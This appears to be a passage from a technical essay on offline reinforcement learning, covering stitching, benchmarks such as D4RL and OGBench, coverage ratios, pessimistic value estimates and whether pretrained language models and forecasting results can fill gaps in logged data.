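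The second condition can fail without any sign of it in the log. Suppose half of all faults are easy, and the quick test finds all of those and no others. Replacement fixes 90% of machines with easy faults and 40% of the others, whether or not the technician has found the fault. Ben's records would look the same as they do now, but running the full test before replacing would not help, and the stitched routine would fix 65% of machines. The Bellman update would still estimate 85%, because it would apply Ben's success rate on easy faults to the hard ones that only Anna's test finds.

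Adding detail to the description can prevent false joins, but it can also leave nothing to join. If the log distinguished faults found by the full test from faults found by the quick test, Anna's and Ben's jobs would no longer share a situation. Every fault found by the full test would lead to a patch, and the update would choose Ben's routine. Someone who knows the machines therefore has to judge which details matter, or the shop has to try the new combination on a few jobs.

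In most real tasks, no two situations are identical. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which almost never does. A log with dozens of measurements per line is more like the fly's case. Stitching then requires the model to recognise that two different situations are similar enough to have similar values, which depends on generalisation as much as on the update rule.

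### The first standard tests

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) made stitching a standard part of testing offline methods. Its example is an agent that has records of journeys from A to B and from B to C, and must get from A to C. In the paper's hardest maze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal and earned a reward only on arrival. A hand-written planner had produced each log by steering the robot around the maze, usually to other destinations.

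In the smallest maze, plain cloning reached the goal in 55% to 65% of attempts, depending on the log. In the four tasks with medium and large mazes, neither cloning nor a method that weights actions by their advantage ever reached it. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which backs up values but lowers them for actions that are rare in the log, reached the goal in 54% and 61% of attempts in the medium maze and about 15% in the large one. Most of the other methods that learn values did no better than cloning in the medium and large mazes, so backing up values was not enough alone.

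These mazes are weaker evidence of stitching than they first appeared. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), citing later work, lists the D4RL robot maze among tasks that don't require it. The maze results also don't show agents outperforming the source of their data. The planner that generated the data could already steer to any point in the maze, and in a simpler set of maze tasks, where a score of 100 means matching the planner, no method scored above 41 on the largest maze. D4RL's walking robots provide better evidence of agents outperforming their source, because many of those logs came from half-trained programs. Fu and colleagues report that offline methods outperformed those programs, but did no better than match the expert when the log came from one.

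D4RL's kitchen tasks used data from people operating a simulated robot arm to do jobs such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The agent had to complete four such jobs in one episode. According to Fu and colleagues, no episode in the "mixed" log completes all four. On that log, cloning completed 1.9 jobs on average and CQL completed 2.0. But *Minari* (2026), a project that regenerated the D4RL data for current simulators, describes the "partial" log as the one that never completes all four. On that log, cloning completed 1.4 and CQL 1.9. Under either description, CQL's advantage over cloning was at most half a job. *Minari* also reports that D4RL is still the default benchmark and that the regenerated data differ slightly from the original, so comparing scores from different years requires knowing which version each paper used.

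### When results beat imitation in theory

Kumar and colleagues worked out guarantees for cloning and for a cautious form of value learning. They measure an agent's loss, meaning how far its expected result falls below that of the best possible policy, in tasks where an episode's total result is at most 1. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the loss is at most:

- Cloning: (C − 1) × H/2 + S × H/N
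- Cautious value learning: √(C × S × H/N) + C × S × H/N

N is the number of lines in the log, S is the number of different situations, and H is roughly the number of steps in the task. Each action in each situation has a ratio of how often the best policy would take it to how often it occurs in the log, and C is the largest of these ratios. In every 100 jobs at the repair shop, the best routine would make 90 replacements after finding the fault, and the log has 25, so C is 90/25, or 3.6.

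The first term for cloning contains no N, so more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it, but both terms for value learning shrink towards zero as the log grows. This formalizes the repair example, in which a million more jobs by Anna and Ben would leave the clone at 60.5%.

If the log comes from a perfect expert, C is 1 and the comparison reverses. When S × H/N is 0.01, the bound for cloning is 0.01 and the bound for value learning is 0.11. Kumar and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on cloning in this case by more than the factors left out here. With near-perfect data, value learning can still do better than cloning if only a few situations are critical. For example, a robot can approach an object along many paths and only has to be precise when it grips. An agent can learn from results that most of these paths are good enough, whereas a clone tries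 to copy each movement.

Their experiments support the idea that an agent can learn more from a varied log than from a flawless one. On three simulated tasks with a robot arm, they trained agents by cloning expert episodes, and trained others with CQL on an equal amount of data from a noisier expert, including failures. Cloning succeeded in 15%, 17% and 33% of attempts, and CQL in 86%, 90% and 92%. Both experts were computer scripts, so the results are weak evidence of how human errors would affect the comparison. They do show that an agent can use failed episodes, which filtering throws away, to learn how to recover.

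### A benchmark that forces stitching

OGBench tests stitching more strictly than D4RL. For each maze, it has one log of long journeys and another of journeys that each cover at most four squares. An agent trained on the second log has to join as many as eight of these short journeys to reach a distant goal. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the four-legged robot reached its goal.

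| Maze and log | Cloning | Values from whole journeys | Backed-up values | Backed-up values with subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, long journeys | 24 | 83 | 16 | 91 |
| Large, short journeys | 3 | 11 | 18 | 67 |
| Giant, long journeys | 0 | 16 | 0 | 65 |
| Giant, short journeys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The method in the second column scores actions by where the logged journeys went, like the weighting that marked down Anna's test because of her patches. It did very well in the large maze with long journeys, but its performance collapsed when it had to join short ones. The method in the last column kept most of its performance. Backed-up values alone don't explain its lead, because the method in the third column also uses them and does poorly on both logs. The last method also picks intermediate subgoals, which seems to have mattered at least as much. No method could join the short journeys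 in the giant maze.

Another OGBench task tests more directly whether an agent can outdo its loggers. A robot arm has to solve a puzzle in which pressing a button changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. The log came from a script that pressed buttons at random, so it contained many examples of what each press does. On a grid of nine buttons, the best method, which backs up values, reached the required pattern in 95% of attempts, compared with 2% for cloning. On a grid of 24 buttons, the best method succeeded in only 12% of attempts. None of the logged behaviour was aimed at solving the puzzle, so the logger's skill can't have been what limited the agent.

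OGBench also exposes a weakness that matters for real logs, where luck affects results. Some of its mazes contain teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, and one exit is a dead end. One method learns distances by assuming that every action has one fixed outcome, so it treated lucky trips through the teleporters as repeatable. It guided a simple moving point to its goal in 86% of attempts in an ordinary large maze, but in 4% of attempts in a maze of the same size with teleporters.

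### Long tasks

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would let stitching scale from small problems to large ones. They used logs of up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size, from four difficult simulated robot tasks. They also removed other obstacles, for example by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and by checking that the logs were varied enough. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving well before the data ran out. Enlarging the model to 591 million parameters wasn't enough to fix this.

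They attribute this to the Bellman update, which builds each estimate on another estimate, so errors accumulate backward from the end of the task. They tested this on a simulated combination lock that has hundreds or thousands of positions and sends the agent back to the start after any wrong choice. The log covered every position evenly. Errors in the estimated values grew with distance from the end, and performance fell faster on long locks when the update moved back one step at a time instead of 64.

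Moving in larger jumps means adding up the results the log recorded over several steps before relying on an estimate. This helped on many of the robot tasks, as did dividing each task into subgoals. Only a method that did both made real progress on all four, but it didn't master them.

In the repair log, a two-step jump covers an entire job, so the value of the full test becomes Anna's 56% and the value of the quick test becomes Ben's 65%. The agent therefore chooses the quick test and misses the 85% routine. An agent that uses recorded results over several steps also inherits whatever the people in the log did during those steps. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the logged behaviour is close to the best possible within short segments. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in some cases no later algorithm can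 recover the information lost this way. On a long task, small steps permit more stitching but accumulate errors, while large steps are more stable but keep the agent closer to what people did.

### Stitching without backing up values

In recent work, Bortkiewicz and colleagues questioned whether stitching requires the Bellman update. They trained agents to carry boxes around a grid. In one test, the agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, they practised with some boxes already in place and then had to move all of them. Methods that learned only from the final results of whole episodes could stitch too. The Bellman update helped somewhat, but network size made a much bigger difference.

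This result weakens the argument that sequence models and other methods without value backup can never stitch. A large enough model may learn that two situations are alike and combine what followed each. But the agents in this study collected new data during training, so the result doesn't show what a model can learn from a log alone. Even with the new data, performance in the diagonal test fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, sometimes because the agent reached arrangements it had never seen in training.

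*ASTRO* (2025) instead adds the missing joins to the data. It estimates how many steps separate two situations, selects pieces of different episodes that seem reachable from one another, and generates the steps between them. A model that can't combine episodes by itself could then imitate the joined ones. But the generated steps are predictions, and if the estimate of what is reachable is wrong, the agent learns a route that doesn't exist.

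### The case for plain cloning

A clone does worse than the people in the log only to the extent that it copies them inaccurately. Value learning can fail more badly because it picks the action with the highest estimated value, which is often highest by luck. Suppose a log contains five attempts at each of ten repairs, and every repair really works half the time. There is an 87% chance that at least one repair shows four or five successes. The agent would choose that repair and estimate its success rate at 80% or more, when the true rate is 50%. In a task with many steps, the update then carries this overestimate back into the value estimates for every earlier decision.

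Learning from results can also fail. Fu and colleagues took a standard method designed for agents that keep collecting data and trained it only on a fixed log. On a log from a half-trained running robot, it scored −4.3, while cloning scored 36.1, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. An agent that can act would soon find out that the action it rates highest doesn't work, but an agent with only the log can't try it. Newer methods reduce the problem by staying close to the recorded actions, which also makes them more like cloning.

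Offline methods have settings that strongly affect performance, and researchers have often chosen them by testing candidate agents in the simulator. Fu and colleagues warn that this makes results look better than an organisation could achieve with only a log. Kumar and colleagues found that CQL without careful tuning generally did worse than cloning on expert data. When they tuned CQL using only the log, it usually matched or beat cloning, even though they scored cloning at its best point during training.

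The gains were smallest on good human data. Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on demonstrations by human experts controlling a simulated robot hand:

| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer a nail | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Open a door | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Twirl a pen | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| Move a ball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tuned CQL and cloning are about level on the first three tasks, given that each figure comes from three training runs and the margins for both methods are 5 to 9 points. Kumar and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which cloning, or cloning only the best episodes, did better than offline reinforcement learning on both expert and weaker demonstrations. An organisation whose log comes from skilled people who mostly work the same way should therefore expect little from value learning, and should keep a well-trained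 clone as the baseline to beat. Value learning is more promising with a log like the repair shop's, where different people are good at different steps and the record shows how each step turned out.

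## Measure which decisions the log covers

An agent could learn the 85% repair routine because the log contains many full tests and many replacements made after a fault was found, even though nobody combined the two. If Ben had made only two such replacements, their success rate would have been weak evidence. An organisation therefore needs to know how much evidence its log contains about the decisions a better policy would make. Machine learning researchers call this coverage, and statisticians call it overlap or positivity.

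### Coverage as a ratio

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage with the ratio C, which appeared earlier for the best policy and can be calculated for any policy π:

C(π) = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all situations s and actions a

Here d(s, a) is the share of steps in which the policy would be in situation s and take action a, and μ(s, a) is the share of log lines with that pair. If C is 1, the policy and the log match exactly. If C is 100, some decision is 100 times as common in the policy's steps as in the log. If the policy would take an action that the log never shows in that situation, C is infinite.

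The table counts decisions per 100 repair jobs, with the ratio to the log in brackets.

| Decision | Log | Full test, then replace | Quick test, then patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 50 | 100 (2) | 0 |
| Quick test | 50 | 0 | 100 (2) |
| Fault found: patch | 45 | 0 | 50 (1.1) |
| Fault found: replace | 25 | 90 (3.6) | 0 |
| Not found: patch | 5 | 0 | 50 (10) |
| Not found: replace | 25 | 10 (0.4) | 0 |

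C is 3.6 for the 85% routine, as before, and 10 for the quick test followed by a patch, which would fix only 40% of machines. Poor coverage of a bad routine can matter, depending on the learning method. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) explains that the guarantee for a learner that simply picks the policy with the highest estimate depends on the coverage of every policy it might pick. A learner that discounts estimates based on little data needs good coverage only of the best policy, but it is harder to implement.

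The log automatically covers anyone who did a fair share of the work. Someone who handled a tenth of the jobs has a C of at most 10, because the log contains all of that person's decisions at a tenth of their natural frequency. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that C can't be computed exactly from a log for the best possible policy, because nobody knows yet what that policy is. An organisation can only estimate C for a policy it is considering.

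### Two worlds that produce the same log

Two hypothetical worlds differ only in the success rate of the controller reset that neither technician thought of. In both, the reset is possible only after the test has found the fault. In the first world, a reset fixes 97% of these machines, so the best plan is to test fully, reset if the test finds the fault and replace the unit if it doesn't. This plan fixes 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 40% = 91.3% of machines. In the second world, a reset works 5% of the time, and the same plan fixes 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

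No line of the log involves a reset, and everything that does appear in it has the same chances in both worlds. Any given log is therefore exactly as likely in one world as in the other. A learning method turns a log into a policy, so it must produce the same policy in both. Let p be the probability that this policy resets the controller after a full test has found the fault, and suppose that it otherwise follows the 85% routine. Its success rate is

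- 85% + 6.3p percentage points where resets work
- 85% − 76.5p percentage points where they don't

Never resetting scores 6.3 points below the best plan in the good world, while always resetting scores 76.5 points below it in the bad one. Resetting in 7.6% of these cases gives the smallest worst-case loss, but that is still 5.8 points in each world. A million more jobs by Anna and Ben would not change these figures, because none of them would include a reset.

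*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives a related argument. Its example has only two situations, and the log meets a popular coverage condition that is weaker than a finite C, but even unlimited data can't identify the best policy.

Choosing between the two possibilities requires an assumption from outside the log. If they are the only two, trying the reset on every fault found improves the expected result when the probability of the good world is above 76.5 / (76.5 + 6.3), or about 92%. That confidence might come from the controller's manual, an engineer, or a model's earlier training on other material. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) builds such beliefs into the measure of coverage by averaging over the worlds that remain plausible instead of preparing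 for the worst of them. This method needs less from the log, but its answer depends on the agent's initial beliefs.

The argument limits what a method can guarantee, but an agent may still do better by luck. One that happened to choose resets in the good world would fix 91.3% of machines. An infinite C for the best policy doesn't rule out every improvement either. In the good world the best plan uses resets, so its C is infinite, yet the log still supports a rise from 60.5% to 85%. Only the remaining 6.3 points can't be guaranteed from the log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the logging policy when the best policy's C is infinite, which is too strong as a claim about every log.

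### Pessimism

More often, a log has a little evidence about an action rather than none. Suppose a repair log of 1,000 jobs gains three more in which Ben found the fault, reseated a loose cable and fixed the machine. Reseating the cable then has a 100% success rate, so a learner that goes by success rates alone would do it for every fault it finds.

This is the same overestimation by luck that was a weakness of value learning. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call it spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* It can happen even when nearly all the data are excellent. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any log size of at least 500 lines, there is a problem where over 90% of the lines show the best action, yet a learner that picks the action with the highest average logged outcome still loses almost 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale.

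The remedy is pessimism, which means lowering each estimate by a penalty that grows as evidence gets thinner. A common choice is

b = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of times the action occurs in that situation, K is the number of estimates the learner makes, and δ is the accepted probability that any of them is off by more than its penalty. With seven estimates (two for the tests and five for the remedies) and δ at 5%, the remedies after a found fault score as follows:

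| Remedy | Times in log | Success rate | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 250 | 90% | 10.6 | 79.4% |
| Patch | 450 | 60% | 7.9 | 52.1% |
| Reseat cable | 3 | 100% | 96.9 | 3.1% |

The learner chooses replacement, and the cable remedy would need 67 successes in a row to overtake it. An action that never occurs in the log gets an estimate of 0 and the full penalty of 1, so a pessimistic learner never resets a controller. Avoiding resets loses 6.3 points in one world but prevents a loss of 76.5 in the other.

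In a task with several steps, the learner subtracts the penalty in each Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

On this log the full test scores 67% and the quick test 47%, so the learner runs the full test and then replaces the unit. Both scores are deliberate underestimates, but the learner still chooses the routine that actually fixes 85% of machines.

### What pessimism guarantees

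Let J(π) be the expected result of any policy π, and J(learner) that of the policy the pessimistic learner chooses. If every estimate is off by no more than its penalty, then

J(π) − J(learner) ≤ 2 × (the sum of the penalties that π would meet on its way, on average)

Jin and colleagues prove this for the best possible policy, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a version for any policy.

The proof for a single decision has three steps. First, an action's estimate is one penalty above its score, and its true value is at most one penalty above its estimate, so its true value is at most its score plus two penalties. Second, the learner chooses the action with the highest score. Third, the chosen action's true value is at least its score, so it falls short of any other action's true value by at most twice that other action's penalty. The chosen action's penalty does not appear in this bound,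 so thin evidence about bad actions does not weaken it.

With 10,000 jobs in the repair log, the penalties along the 85% routine are 2.4 points for the test and 3.4 for the replacement. Doubled, they come to 11.5 points. The learner will therefore fix at least 73.5% of machines, with a probability of 95% and without having touched one. From about 3,300 jobs, the guaranteed figure is higher than Ben's 65%. (All this assumes that the log describes each situation completely.)

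The guarantee can also be written in terms of C. For a single kind of decision with A possible actions and N lines of data, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a version with all its constants:

loss ≤ 4 × √( C × ln(4A/δ) / N )

Here C is the coverage of the best action, so if C is finite, the loss shrinks towards zero as the log grows. The same analysis shows that the learner does nearly as well as any other covered action. For tasks with many steps, Chen and colleagues find the same pattern as in the earlier bound for cautious value learning. Halving the acceptable loss requires four times as many lines, and doubling C requires twice as many. No method can manage with fewer lines in the worst case, apart from constants and slowly growing factors.

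These formulas show what drives the need for data, but they are poor forecasts. For the choice of remedy after a found fault, with 703 lines and a C of 2.8, the formula allows a loss of up to 59 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take nearly 100,000 lines. Yet with the example's 703 lines, the learner already picks the best remedy it could have learned.

When a log comes from near-experts, a simpler method is to copy the most common action. Rashidinejad and colleagues find that this works extremely well if there is only one kind of situation and the best action makes up most of the log. With several kinds of situation it can fail, because the wrong action may be the most common in a few of them even if the log is excellent overall. At a C of 1.2, the resulting loss can be as large as 0.2 however long the log grows, while the pessimistic learner's loss keeps shrinking.

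### What this means for a human-level cap

An agent can outperform the best person in its log. The guarantee compares the agent with the best policy the log covers. That coverage includes everyone who did a fair share of the work, so with enough data the agent performs at least nearly as well as the best of them. It does much better where the log supports a better combination of their decisions.

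The best covered policy is the ceiling on what a method can guarantee from the log alone. An agent may still exceed it through luck or knowledge from outside the log. Coverage is also a matter of degree, because each policy's penalties shrink gradually as the log grows. A policy that is too risky to judge on 1,000 jobs may be easy to judge on 100,000.

For open-ended work, the two-worlds argument supports part of Silver and Sutton's case. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes coverage from a fixed log as "inherited, not constructed", and an agent that can't act has no way to add the missing actions. But the argument doesn't show how far above human performance the ceiling lies, and it assumes that the agent knows nothing about untried actions. How much that assumption matters depends on what else the agent knows.

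### Coverage in long tasks

Suppose the logged action matches a new policy's choice 80% of the time at each step. The share of twenty-step episodes that match throughout is 0.8^20, or 1.15%, which is about 115 episodes in a log of 10,000. The table gives the number for other match rates and episode lengths.

| Agreement per step | 2 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,400 | 115 | 0.1 |
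| 95% | 9,025 | 3,585 | 769 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 8,179 | 6,050 |

A method that judges a policy by complete episodes that follow it can use only these few. Value backup needs agreement at only one step at a time, which is why stitching is possible. If the logged episodes keep returning to situations that the new policy would also reach, about 8,000 of the 10,000 lines for the twentieth step show the right action in a relevant situation, whatever happened in the first nineteen. The repair log is an extreme case, since no whole job follows the 85% routine, but each of its steps occurs hundreds of times in 1,000 jobs.

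But value backup, like stitching, assumes that the log's description of each situation includes everything that affects what happens next. Jin and colleagues call a log that meets this assumption compliant. The example of easy and hard faults violated it, and so does confounding, in which something unrecorded influences both the choice and the result. Otherwise, loggers can choose their actions however they like, and even change their habits as they learn.

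The saving also disappears if episodes that leave the new policy's path never return to it. After a surgeon removes an organ, the rest of that patient's record provides no evidence about patients who kept theirs. In the twenty-step example, only about 144 of the 10,000 episodes would still be in a relevant situation at the last step, and about 115 of those would show the right action. C would be about 87, compared with 1.25 if the episodes always rejoined. Organisations with long tasks therefore need to know how often cases that start differently end up in comparable situations.

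### Coverage in detailed records

Recording more about each case can help, but it also makes coverage much harder to achieve, as *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows. For a choice between two treatments, the paper defines strict overlap as the condition that every kind of case has a probability of at least η of getting each one. If η is 10%, doctors must give each treatment to at least 10% of every kind of patient.

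This turns out to force the two groups of patients to be nearly alike. For groups of equal size and p unrelated details, the average difference between the groups, in standard deviations, can be at most

√( (1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / p )

With η at 10%, the limit is 0.84 for 10 details, 0.27 for 100 and 0.08 for 1,000. Doctors who choose treatments for good reasons will often produce larger differences than that.

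Suppose that each of many unrelated yes-or-no details is present in 55% of the patients who got one drug and 45% of those who got the other. A single detail barely helps anyone guess which drug a patient got, but the best possible guess is right 84% of the time with 100 details and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000. With that many details, hardly any patient resembles someone who got the other drug.

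Analysts often drop the cases without overlap, a step called trimming. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases in which each treatment has a probability of at least η is at most the error rate of the best guess of the treatment, divided by η. In the example with 1,000 details and η at 10%, fewer than one case in a hundred would remain. What an agent learned from those cases would apply to a small and unusual group.

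Leaving out details can improve overlap, but it risks omitting something important. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that including more details usually makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but also makes the treatment more predictable and overlap less plausible. An organisation that drops the patient's blood pressure to gain overlap may lose the reason for the doctor's choice.

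The problem is milder in some logs. If doctors base a choice on only three details, hundreds of others don't reduce overlap, and strongly related details reduce it less than unrelated ones. Random assignment removes the problem for the treatments it assigns. A strict protocol makes it worse, because if every patient with a certain reading gets the same drug, the log contains no evidence about how the alternative works for them, however many patients it covers. Assuming that a treatment benefits everyone equally allows conclusions about patients who all received the same treatment, but that assumption also comes from outside the log.

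### When good coverage is not enough

The guarantees for pessimism so far rely on a separate count of how often each situation occurs. Most real logs have far too many situations for this, so agents use a model that estimates values for situations that aren't in the log. Ideally, good coverage and a suitable model would then be enough, and the amount of data needed would depend on the model's complexity rather than the number of situations.

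Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that this hope fails in the worst case. Their construction has two actions, a C of at most 16 for every policy, and only two candidate sets of values for the model to choose between, which together contain the correct values for every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of lines that grows with the cube root of the number of situations, so a thousand times as many situations require at least ten times as many lines. Real tasks can have too many situations to count.

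The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. Their log includes situations that no policy could reach, and these create misleading correlations with the situations that matter. Adding data about irrelevant cases can therefore make a learning problem harder. In a second construction, which uses only data that real policies could have produced, the number of lines must grow either with the number of situations or exponentially with C or the length of the task.

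Stronger assumptions restore the guarantee. The usual one, completeness, requires that applying the Bellman update to any values the model can represent produces values it can also represent. Adding a single new function to those the model can represent may break completeness, so a larger model isn't automatically safer. These are worst-case results, and the successful agents in the maze and puzzle tests show that real problems are often easier. Still, the results mean that a good coverage figure alone cannot prove that an agent has learned the best covered policy.

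### Checks to run on a log

The simplest check is a table of how often each action occurs in each type of case, together with its success rate. People who know the work should choose the types, since their relevance matters more than their number. Where a count is zero or in single digits, the log provides little or no evidence to guide a new policy. As a rough guide, the penalty formula gives about 185 log lines for estimating one success rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 740 for estimating it to within 5.

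Such a table can hide gaps within each type. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of deaths from severe sepsis, notes that scatterplots readily reveal gaps when there are few details, but that strong overlap is hard to obtain when there are many. Another way to find gaps is to train a program to predict the logged action from everything the log records, and test it on cases it hasn't seen. D'Amour and colleagues' result for two treatments implies that if the program is right 98% of the time, one treatment must have had a probability of 2% or less in some cases.

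Another check is the effective sample size, which estimates how many lines of data collected under the new policy would be as informative as the log. Give each line a weight w, equal to the ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a) for its situation and action. The effective sample size is then

(sum of all w)² / (sum of all w²)

In 100 repair jobs, the 85% routine gives 25 repair lines a weight of 3.6, another 25 a weight of 0.4 and the rest zero. This works out to 10,000/328, or about 30, so for judging the repair step, a log of 1,000 jobs gives about as much information as 300 jobs done the new way. If the calculation uses whole jobs instead, the log has no data that matches the routine. An analyst should calculate the figure for whole episodes when judging a policy by whole episodes, and step by step when relying on value backup.

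The effective sample size can look adequate even when the log lacks most of a plan's repairs, as the reset plan shows. The log has no lines with resets, so the only repair lines with any weight are the 25 replacements after a fault was not found. Their effective sample size is 25, close to the 30 for the routine that works. But the weights should average about 1 over all lines, and here they average 0.1 because 90% of the plan's repairs are missing from the log. The average weight should therefore always accompany the effective sample size.

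The most direct check is to list the new policy's choices and count how many are rare in the log for that type of case. The count depends on which situations are included. On the situations in the repair log, the reset plan would make an unlogged choice in 70 of 100 jobs, because the technicians found the fault in 70. If the plan were in use, it would make an unlogged choice in 90, because it always runs the full test and so finds more faults. An analyst can estimate the second figure by using the log's frequencies to work out, step by step, which situations the new policy would reach. If most of a policy's predicted advantage comes from its rare choices, the analyst can replace those choices with the best well-covered ones and recalculate the result. For the reset plan, this leaves the 85% routine.

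## Judge what pretrained knowledge adds where the log is silent

The coverage checks ignore anything the agent learned outside the log. But many agents now start from a language model already trained on a large share of what people have written. A model trained on controller manuals may predict fairly well what a reset does before it is trained on any repair jobs. Such expectations, called its pretrained prior, might fill some of the gaps in a log.

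### Covering features instead of exact cases

Suppose the repair shop starts recording which part was faulty. In the new log, patching fixes 60% of pumps and 50% of valves, and replacement fixes 90% of pumps, but nobody has replaced a valve. Valve replacement therefore has no coverage if we count exact cases. But the log contains many valves and many replacements, and if replacement adds 30 percentage points whatever the part, it should fix 80% of valves. Counting features instead of exact cases greatly reduces the data needed. Twenty yes-or-no features produce over a million cases, while a formula with one fixed effect per feature has only 21 numbers to estimate.

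A pretrained model can draw on far more features than the log records. It may have learned from people who never worked at the shop how valves differ from pumps, or what resets do to other equipment. The strongest version of this claim is that hardly any sensible action is entirely new to such a model. If so, an analyst should measure coverage over the features that actions share, and treat an action as uncovered only if nothing like it appears in the log or the pretraining text. The models that Abreu and colleagues tested relied on such shared structure when they combined facts from different experts.

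But the 80% is only a prediction. If new valves need a calibration tool that the shop doesn't own, replacement might work only 20% of the time, and, as in the two-worlds argument, the log would be exactly the same. Pretraining can make one world seem more likely than the other, but the log can't show whether the model's confidence is justified. The shop would learn more by replacing even one valve. Otherwise, it can only check how often such models' predictions have come true elsewhere.

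### Why forecasts are easier to learn from

Most of that evidence comes from forecasts of public events. Whether a law passes rarely depends on what a forecaster thought of its chances. Once the outcome is known, anyone can use it to score every forecast that somebody might have made, so a log of resolved questions has no gap in tried actions. The usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

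Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the event happened, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. The outcome is enough to score both forecasts, so a model can learn from both even if it made only one. A repair log records what happened after the technician tried a patch, but not what would have happened with a replacement. Good forecasting results are therefore evidence about a model's knowledge and judgement, but they don't test whether it can learn from a log that lacks the results of untried actions.

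Forecasting tests can leak their answers. Developers usually test on past events because waiting for new ones takes months, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out that a model may recall the outcome from its pretraining text. The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a company shuts down, journalists write less about it, so a program that generates questions from later news will mostly produce questions about companies that survived. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives this example and also shows search engines returning articles that reveal the outcome despite a date limit.

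### Predicting the results of AI research

Forecasting an experiment's result is closer to making a decision, because a researcher might choose to run that experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting past a chatbot's safety rules. They trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 of the earlier pairs and combined it with a paper-search program. Researchers had already tried both ideas in each pair, and the system had to predict which had done better on most of the tests. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

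The models needed both pretrained knowledge and training on earlier results to predict well. Before that training, GPT-4.1 was right 51.4% of the time, and other leading models of the period also did about as well as guessing, even with the paper search. The same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasoned better and knew more about recent research.

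For the human comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs in their own areas of language research, with five people on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards by results on the same pairs, got 27 right, two fewer than the system. Choosing the experts this way raises their score, but the sample is too small to settle whether the system is better than they are, since the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each prediction.

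The protection against leakage is good. Every test pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search program returned only papers from before that date. A stricter test used 33 pairs based on ideas that had never appeared online, some of which an AI system had generated. The system got 21 right (63.6%), though guessing could fairly easily score that high. The researchers also checked whether the system relied on surface features, such as how specialised an idea sounded. Across 289 such features, its average accuracy was 81.3% where the feature pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it didn't. They could not rule out that it still used misleading cues.

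### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), the training set held over 110,000 questions. The model matched or beat o1, then one of OpenAI's best models, and its bets earned more than 10% in simulated trading. It worked only from headlines supplied with each question, so it couldn't search for the outcome, though a headline published after the outcome could still reveal it.

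Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated their training questions from news reports instead. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial ones. To limit leakage, they took both the questions and the background material from a fixed archive of old articles. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes the same method with the further safeguard that all the evidence for a question predates its resolution by more than 30 days.

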